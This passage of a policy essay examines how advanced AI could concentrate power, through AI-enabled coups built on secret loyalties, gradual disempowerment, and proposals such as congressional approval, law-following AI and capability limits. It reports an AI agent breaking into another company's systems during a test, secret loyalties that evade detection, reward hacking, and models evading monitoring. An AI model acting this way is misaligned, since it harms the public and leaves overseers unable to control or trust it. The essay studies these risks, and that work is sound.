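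Developers would also have to decide what counts as unlawful. In South Korea in 2024, soldiers could see that the president and the National Assembly disagreed, and many did as little as possible. An AI system needs instructions or habits from its training for such a dispute, because an order to follow both the law and the president is not enough when the two conflict.

A government that dislikes a supplier's limits can also change suppliers, as the US Defense Department did in its dispute with Anthropic. A model trained to refuse certain orders restrains a government only if the government can't replace it with one that obeys.

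Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, suggested that executives might hesitate because successfully building an AI with a secret loyalty would show them that such loyalties can escape detection. They would then have reason to wonder whether the AI was hiding another loyalty, or aims of its own, from them. Davidson replied that a company could keep its best tests out of the AI's training, teach it to pass only the weaker tests that outsiders use, and so still have grounds to trust it. He conceded that an executive who worried about this would be slower to put the system into weapons. But this worry deters only cautious people, and someone who attempts a coup may not be cautious.

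### Could one group get far ahead?

If several groups have similar AI, they can inspect one another's systems and resist a takeover. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading developers to fall, partly because the cost of building the most capable models was growing by a factor of about 2.5 each year. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on a prominent test of difficult science questions.

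They also report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling by a factor of three each year, which helps rivals. At that rate, a rival two years behind could match an old model with a ninth of the original computing power, while the leader would be spending about six times as much as before on a new one. Old abilities therefore spread quickly, but only a few rich companies have the newest ones.

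A lead matters more when progress is fast. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. At that speed, nine times the usual, a rival four months behind would be missing three years' worth of progress at recent rates. METR's 2026 estimate for Anthropic was about twice the earlier speed, which would make the same lead worth only eight months of progress at that earlier speed. But people were still doing part of the research, so METR's estimate doesn't measure the effect of full automation.

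The main American AI companies seemed fairly close in capability in 2026. Models from four of them were persuasive, and the Defense Department was able to start replacing Claude with other companies' systems. Having several suppliers makes it harder for any one company to dominate the government.

AI companies can be close to one another without sharing everything. In April 2026, Anthropic judged a new model, Claude Mythos, too dangerous to release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave selected partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, access to the model to strengthen their defences. This let defenders benefit from the model before most attackers could use it, but it also left a private company to decide which organisations counted as defenders.

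Equal access to AI also does less to stop a head of state than to stop a company. In the AXRP interview, Davidson points out that other people can't install their own AI in robots that the government owns. A lawyer with an excellent model can write a better case against the president, but the president's model may be the only one with authority to move troops or stop a payment. Access to AI helps defenders most while courts and legislatures can still give orders that somebody will carry out.

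### How likely is a coup?

Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 percent, a number he called "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that a few companies would develop extremely capable AI under weak oversight. He was less sure that anyone would try something as flagrant as a secret loyalty, or that it would work. If two such steps each had a 40 percent chance, the chance of both would be 16 percent, before allowing for anything else that might go wrong. He then wondered whether his estimate should be higher, because either a company or a president might make the attempt. If each route had an independent 10 percent chance, the total would be 19 percent.

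These figures are one researcher's judgment, and there is no record of similar events to check them against. Established democracies have rarely had military coups, but their armies were made up of people, so their history is not conclusive evidence of what would happen with armies of machines. Davidson thinks the risk is larger in countries such as China and Russia, whose leaders already face fewer checks.

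The 10 percent estimate depends most on whether an army replaces most of its soldiers with autonomous weapons and whether a developer gains a lead so large that rivals cannot inspect its systems. By late 2026, no army had done this and no developer was known to have such a lead. The estimate could quickly look too low if either happened, but it would look too high if robots stayed clumsy and several companies remained close in capability.

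### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose their leverage without anyone trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. People can influence them deliberately by voting, boycotting and striking. But a government also has reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated because it depends on taxes from their work, and firms have reason to make what people want because people have wages to spend. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent of the economy for over a century.

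In this account, each decision to replace people makes sense to whoever makes it. A firm that keeps human managers loses business to one that replaces them. Workers then earn and spend less, young people have less reason to train, and the firms that have grown rich can lobby against laws to protect human jobs. Voters might want to stop this, but their political power would be shrinking along with the economic power they were trying to defend.

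A strike costs a government less revenue when most of that revenue comes from AI companies rather than people's work. Suppose a government raises 80 of every 100 units of revenue from people's work and 20 from AI companies. If half the workforce stopped work for a year, the government would lose 40 units. If work brought in only 10 units and AI companies brought in 90, the same strike would cost the government 5, and machines might already be doing the strikers' jobs.

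Oil-rich countries offer a rough comparison. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that oil provides about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway, 70 percent in the Gulf states and 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea, whose ruling family treats the country as its own property. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were strong before it found oil, much as Stasavage argues that European assemblies survived because they came before powerful bureaucracies. Or it may have stayed democratic because 70 percent of its revenue comes from elsewhere. Only the first explanation is encouraging for existing democracies, and there are too few cases to tell which is right.

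In the same interview, Qureshi reasonably objected that political rights don't depend only on economic usefulness, since pensioners and unemployed people keep their votes in rich democracies although they produce little. Hadshar agreed that values matter and did not expect Americans to lose the vote. She imagined candidates competing to offer the most generous payments while a few rich people decided foreign policy and investment. Pensioners are also protected because a government still needs their working relatives and fellow voters. If nobody's work mattered, they would lose that protection, and people who lived on state payments could not threaten to withhold anything.

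Hadshar helped to write *AI-Enabled Coups*, but she thinks that gradual changes of this kind, and people's declining ability to understand what is going on, deserve more attention than Davidson gives them. She expects that a coup, if there is one, may happen late, after institutions have changed so much that plans to protect today's government are out of date.

A weakness of the gradual account is that it is hard to disprove, since prosperity, continued elections and rising payments all fit it. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. A long pause in progress would leave many people with work that others need. Very rapid job losses could also interrupt the process by provoking strikes and new laws while strikes are still effective. In response to the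 hope that people would resist, Kulveit and colleagues argue that pressure in one part of society weakens the defences in others, but they do not estimate how strong this effect is.

They also differ from Davidson and colleagues about who would end up in charge. A coup puts a person or small group in power. In the gradual version, owners and officials hand decisions to AI because it makes them faster and better, until the work is too fast and complicated for anybody to supervise. Even the few people still nominally in control might be unable to change course.

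## Can friction be kept or rebuilt on purpose?

When technology removes an obstacle to the use of power, lawmakers can put another in its place, as Congress did in 1968 when it required a judge's order for wiretaps. Reformers have proposed requiring the government to get permission before using AI, building AI systems that refuse unlawful orders, giving better tools to the people who watch the government, and slowing the development of AI. Most of these proposals reflect Brandeis's view that some inefficiency is worth having.

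### Asking Congress first

O'Keefe proposes that Congress ban the executive branch from using AI in the functions most open to abuse, then lift the ban one AI system at a time. The restricted functions, called "Protected Use Cases", might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the United States. Many federal agencies would be entirely exempt.

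To use AI in a protected function, the president would send Congress a description of a particular system, including its safeguards, its test results, who could operate it and for what purposes. After negotiating changes, Congress would vote on an ordinary law permitting that system. The permission could expire after a set time, or lapse if officials broke its conditions. Agencies could develop and test systems without permission, since otherwise they would have no specific system to propose. Employees who deliberately broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties, as would companies that deliberately helped them.

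O'Keefe compares this to the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. The Senate concentrates on the top posts because any one junior official can do only limited harm. If a single AI system did the work of a whole department, its design would matter at least as much as who runs the department. Congress also can't write a rule in advance for every design choice, but it can judge a particular system, much as senators judge a nominee's character without defining good character in law.

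The proposal restores the possibility of refusal by changing what happens if Congress does nothing. At present, a president can generally deploy a system unless Congress forbids it, and forbidding it over a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Under O'Keefe's rule, the president would need a majority in each house to go ahead. The Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. Those majorities could refuse a system, but they are up to 31 votes short of overriding a veto in the House and 11 short in the Senate. The rule itself is hard to enact because the president it would restrain could veto it, and overriding that veto would also take two-thirds of both houses.

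If the president's party controlled Congress, Congress might approve everything, and the new veto would be, in Tsebelis's term, absorbed. The penalties are also weaker than they look, because the prosecutors who would enforce them work for the president. O'Keefe models them on the penalties in the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress hasn't appropriated, and prosecutors appear never to have charged anyone under that law. Companies might be more cautious, since a later administration could prosecute them.

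Congress could also block useful systems through gridlock, which O'Keefe accepts is a reasonable concern. O'Keefe answers that transforming the executive branch without more aggressive oversight would be disastrous. This judgement about which mistake is worse is easier to accept for a system that chooses whom to prosecute than for one that helps detectives search old files.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

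Congress can't watch an approved system constantly, so the system's own behaviour matters too. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and two colleagues proposed designing AI agents to refuse to break the law, even when the person they work for orders it. They contrasted these agents with "AI henchmen", which would be loyal to that person but not to the law.

Law-following AI would restore some of the friction lost when a government uses AI to replace officials who might refuse illegal orders. An official may refuse because they fear prosecution under the next president or find the order repugnant. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* argues that AI systems will have no such reasons to resist unless the law requires developers to build some in.

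But an agent can obey the law and still help a ruler misuse power. After March 1933 the German cabinet could make laws by itself, so an AI that followed German law would have helped enforce the ban on other parties. Better laws also have loopholes. O'Keefe acknowledges that clever AI systems will be good at finding them, and that a law-following system may exploit them because doing so is legal by definition. This is one reason O'Keefe gives for adding congressional approval.

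Someone also has to decide what the law requires. Developers would settle routine questions by how they trained the model. For disputed ones, the obvious authority inside the executive branch is the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions other agencies treat as binding. But its lawyers work for the president. In August 2002 the office advised that the CIA could lawfully waterboard a prisoner. In June 2004 Jack Goldsmith, who had since become head of the office, withdrew the opinion that supplied the legal reasoning. In the meantime the FBI had kept its agents out of such interrogations. If AI had been doing the work, one instruction to accept the office's opinions would have prevented every copy from refusing to take part.

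Courts are more independent, but they usually rule after the event. Designers could tell a law-following military AI to stop whenever an order's legality is in serious doubt, which would have protected South Korea's National Assembly in 2024. But the same instruction would let anyone with a plausible legal argument halt an army during an invasion.

Lawfare discusses whether government AI could comply automatically with court orders. This would make it much harder for officials to ignore orders or delay complying with them. But one judge's mistake or a forged order could then stop a whole department, so the system would need a reliable way to verify that orders are authentic and a fast route to appeal.

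### Faster checks

Congress could also help the people who oversee the government keep up with it, rather than slow the government down. Congress used to have its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* recommends reviving the office or creating something similar, because legislators now depend heavily on lobbyists and the executive branch for technical advice. O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with separate staff for each party, so that both have experts they trust. The office could test proposed systems, including classified ones, and examine other people's evaluations.

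Government AI could also report directly to Congress. The public learned of the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq because people inside the government spoke up. An AI system designed to keep secrets won't expose such abuses. Lawfare suggests research on systems that would alert Congress to abuses, send committees continuous updates or comply automatically with their subpoenas.

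To protect people who still work on AI, Asterisk supports the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover employees of AI companies who report serious dangers even if nobody has broken a law. Employees punished for reporting would first complain to the Labor Department, but could go to court if it had not decided within 180 days. A hostile administration could delay a case but not stop it by doing nothing.

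AI could make it much cheaper for ordinary people to sue the government. But Mowshowitz warns that courts may be overwhelmed if filing a lawsuit becomes almost effortless, since their procedures depend on suing being slow and expensive.

Citizens can also deliberate about what the government should do. A citizens' assembly, in which a sample of the public studies an issue and makes recommendations, typically has 50 to 200 members. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI could extend this kind of discussion to tens of thousands of people by translating and summarising what they write and keeping the exchange civil. Past participants learned more about policy and became less hostile to their opponents. But most of that evidence comes from small groups with trained facilitators, so it doesn't show that a much larger online version would work as well. AI summaries also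 tend to underrepresent minority views, which is a serious fault if the government is mistreating a minority.

Enríquez and colleagues want AI to make information easier to find, but not to reduce the friction of deliberation, because people need time to understand one another and change their minds. Some of the platforms they admire add friction by limiting how often each person can comment or by making people respond to others before posting their own views.

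If they are right, faster checks can't fully catch up with a fast abuser. In the earlier model, the abuser needed 6 days and the check needed 41, including 20 for deliberation. Suppose gathering and reading evidence takes 15 of those 20 days, and AI cuts this to 1. The check then takes 27 days, which is still 21 days too late. Stopping the abuser in time would also require a compulsory delay.

Legislators also have to want to use their new tools. A member of Congress who supports the president may learn of an abuse within minutes and do nothing about it.

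### Three bills to slow AI companies

By 4 December 2026, Congress had three major proposals to regulate the companies that develop the most capable AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

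| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | A company would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models would have to meet government standards, and the regulator could limit how fast their capabilities grow |

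The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that deals directly with the speed of development. The regulator could require companies to keep people meaningfully involved in AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research. Such a requirement would make it harder for an executive to pass a secret loyalty from one generation of AI to the next, because more people would see the work. The Act would also make developers liable for harm to others from actions they had not intended their models to take.

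Most of the Act's measures would not start until 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, those 18 months would bring about as much progress as three years at the earlier rate. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, which reduces the danger from the delay. But until evaluators were working inside the companies, the secretary would have to rely heavily on what the companies disclosed.

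The bills are also far from becoming law. Ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes 60 votes, four more than the Democrats will have. AP reports that President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the AI industry. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Maloy.

Drafting errors are another risk. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Two days later, members of Congress introduced a fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured tests. The break-in began during an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model, so the bill might not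 have covered the incident that prompted it.

A deadline can remove a restriction too. The American AI Security Act, which two representatives introduced in November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a powerful new model, with a possible 30-day extension. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a company could release its model if the government missed the deadline. This protects companies from a slow agency, but an understaffed one would end up approving models without examining them.

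All these bills would put friction on companies, but officials who answer to the president would apply it. A president could use the power to block models against a company that had displeased the government, as the Defense Department used its power over suppliers against Anthropic. A law that protects the public from AI companies could therefore make those companies easier for a president to control, unless courts can quickly overturn decisions made in bad faith.

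### Limits on capability

Companies could also agree to slow down. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed a common limit, rising over time, on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people could still monitor what the model was doing. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), one reason for a limit is that even an AI system with the right goals could slip beyond human control if it were too far ahead of people.

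OpenAI would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gave the correct next word a one-in-ten chance would score 10, and a better model would score lower. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. They often report it as "loss", the logarithm of perplexity.

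Limits based on perplexity have an advantage over limits on computing power, because a company can make a better model with the same computers by using them more efficiently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone at METR who prefers perplexity for this reason. It is also a single number that companies can compare.

Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) argues that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most important is that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers and completed tasks. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives Kaplan's figures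 for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that no model's loss may fall below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which was considerably more capable.

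OpenAI wasn't trying to evade a limit when it built those models, but Kaplan expects the measure to become less reliable once companies have a reason to manipulate it. A company could keep its loss just above the limit and put its effort into reinforcement learning instead. That might make AI more dangerous, because flawed rewards can train a model to maximize its score instead of doing what its developers wanted.

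A limit on perplexity would still slow progress somewhat. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52 percent as fast as it did among the best of these models at any perplexity, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If this held for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if a cap pushed companies to work harder on other ways of improving their models.

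Kaplan would combine measures including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors based at the companies. Anthropic would also delay using a new model to build its successor. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

A fixed wait slows companies more as they get faster. Suppose a company takes six months to build each model and relies on its newest one to build the next. A three-month wait after each model would cut its output of two models a year by a third. If AI later lets it build a model in one month, it could produce twelve a year without the wait but only three with it. In practice, the company could keep using older models during the wait, so it would slow down less than this.

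OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, and Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. But OpenAI complained that it doesn't know whether its rivals follow similar standards, and that uncertainty makes voluntary limits hard to sustain.

### What friction costs

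Asterisk concedes that spreading authority more widely would also slow a future administration with good policies. Mowshowitz gives the example of houses and power lines, which many places have made so hard to build that people can't live where they want to. The scarcity of houses benefits existing homeowners. A local government that wants to help people move in faces the same obstacles as one that wants to demolish the existing owners' homes.

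Established companies can benefit in the same way. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) describes a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology that AI audits could create "regulatory moats", rules that keep new competitors out. A $5 million audit would take 0.05 percent of annual revenue from a company earning $10 billion, but half from one earning $10 million. The AI Kill Switch Act deals with this by covering only systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. But that also exempts a rich newcomer that has a powerful model and no sales.

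Friction often falls hardest on people with the least power. Enríquez and colleagues note that public hearings favour those with free time and confidence over shift workers, working parents and people who don't speak the language well. Gao, in *Friction Is a Feature, an Interview with Bruce Schneier*, treats language barriers as a friction that democracies should want to remove. The European Union has 24 official languages, and machine translation can let more of its citizens follow debates and use public services without taking away anyone's protection.

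Rulers can also use friction to keep people ignorant. The political scientist Margaret Roberts describes how China's government does this in *Censored* (2018). It punishes some writers and activists, but for most people it relies on making information inconvenient to find. It blocks foreign websites, slows down pages and pushes unwelcome results lower in searches. People could get around the blocks with software that took a little time and money, but most didn't bother. Those who did tended to be richer, better educated and more interested in politics. Slow pages also cause less resentment than arrests, because readers may blame their connection.

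This method can fail when a government uses it suddenly. China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. William Hobbs and Roberts found that many users then got software to bypass the block and keep using a service they already liked. The software also gave them access to other sites that the government had blocked for years.

Roberts's findings suggest that small inconveniences restrain large numbers of mildly interested people much better than a few determined ones. Inconvenience therefore suits a censor, who mainly needs to stop information from spreading widely, but is less useful against a ruler who wants to stay in power illegally. An extra form may discourage a bored official from looking up a neighbour's records, but stopping a determined president takes a person or institution that can refuse.

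### Tests for a useful friction

A friction is more useful if it slows the people who might misuse power more than the people who would stop them. *Desirable Inefficiency* (2018), by the legal scholar Paul Ohm and the computer scientist Jonathan Frankle, shows how engineers achieve something similar with computer systems that are inefficient on purpose. For example, the stock exchange IEX sends orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, delaying them by 350 millionths of a second. Ordinary investors don't notice the delay, but firms that profit by reacting slightly faster than everyone else lose much of their advantage.

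By this test, O'Keefe's proposal does well because the delay falls on the executive. Slowing American AI companies would fail it if Chinese companies overtook them as a result, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this is less likely than many people think. It estimates that Chinese AI is six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not learn from American ones. If American companies held back each new model for longer, their Chinese rivals would have less to copy. The argument is stronger for delayed releases than for restrictions on computing power or research, which would reduce the American lead.

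Friction also needs an exception for emergencies. Without one, officials facing a real crisis will break the rule, and may find it easier to break again. But an exception that stays available can become routine, as emergency decrees did in Weimar Germany. The 1968 wiretap statute has a better design. In certain emergencies, officials may start listening without a judge's order, but they must apply for one within 48 hours and stop if the judge refuses. Congress could add something similar to O'Keefe's proposal by letting a president deploy an unapproved system against a cyberattack for a few weeks, after which the permission would end unless Congress voted to extend it. This is safer than letting the permission continue until Congress votes to end it, because a divided Congress often can't agree to do either.

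The last test is whether a friction will survive cheaper technology. Apple designed the iPhone so that checking each passcode takes about 80 milliseconds. The owner barely notices, but someone trying all million six-digit codes would need about 22 hours, even without the longer waits that the phone imposes after several wrong guesses. A chip ten times faster would cut that to just over two hours unless Apple made the check harder to compute. Bitcoin, a digital currency, makes this kind of adjustment automatically. Computers must solve a puzzle to add a block of transactions to its records, and the puzzle gets harder when they start solving it too quickly. Solving these puzzles uses an enormous amount of electricity. Mowshowitz advises choosing frictions that destroy as little as possible, such as a fee, since whoever receives the money can spend it.

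Many legal safeguards depend on paperwork taking time, so AI could make them ineffective. An officer who wants a search warrant has to write an application explaining the grounds for suspicion, and AI could write a thousand of these in an afternoon. If judges signed them after a quick glance, the requirement would remain in force but would no longer limit the number of searches. A rule that the judge must question an officer about each application would stay effective longer, because a judge can hold only so many hearings in a day, however quickly AI writes.
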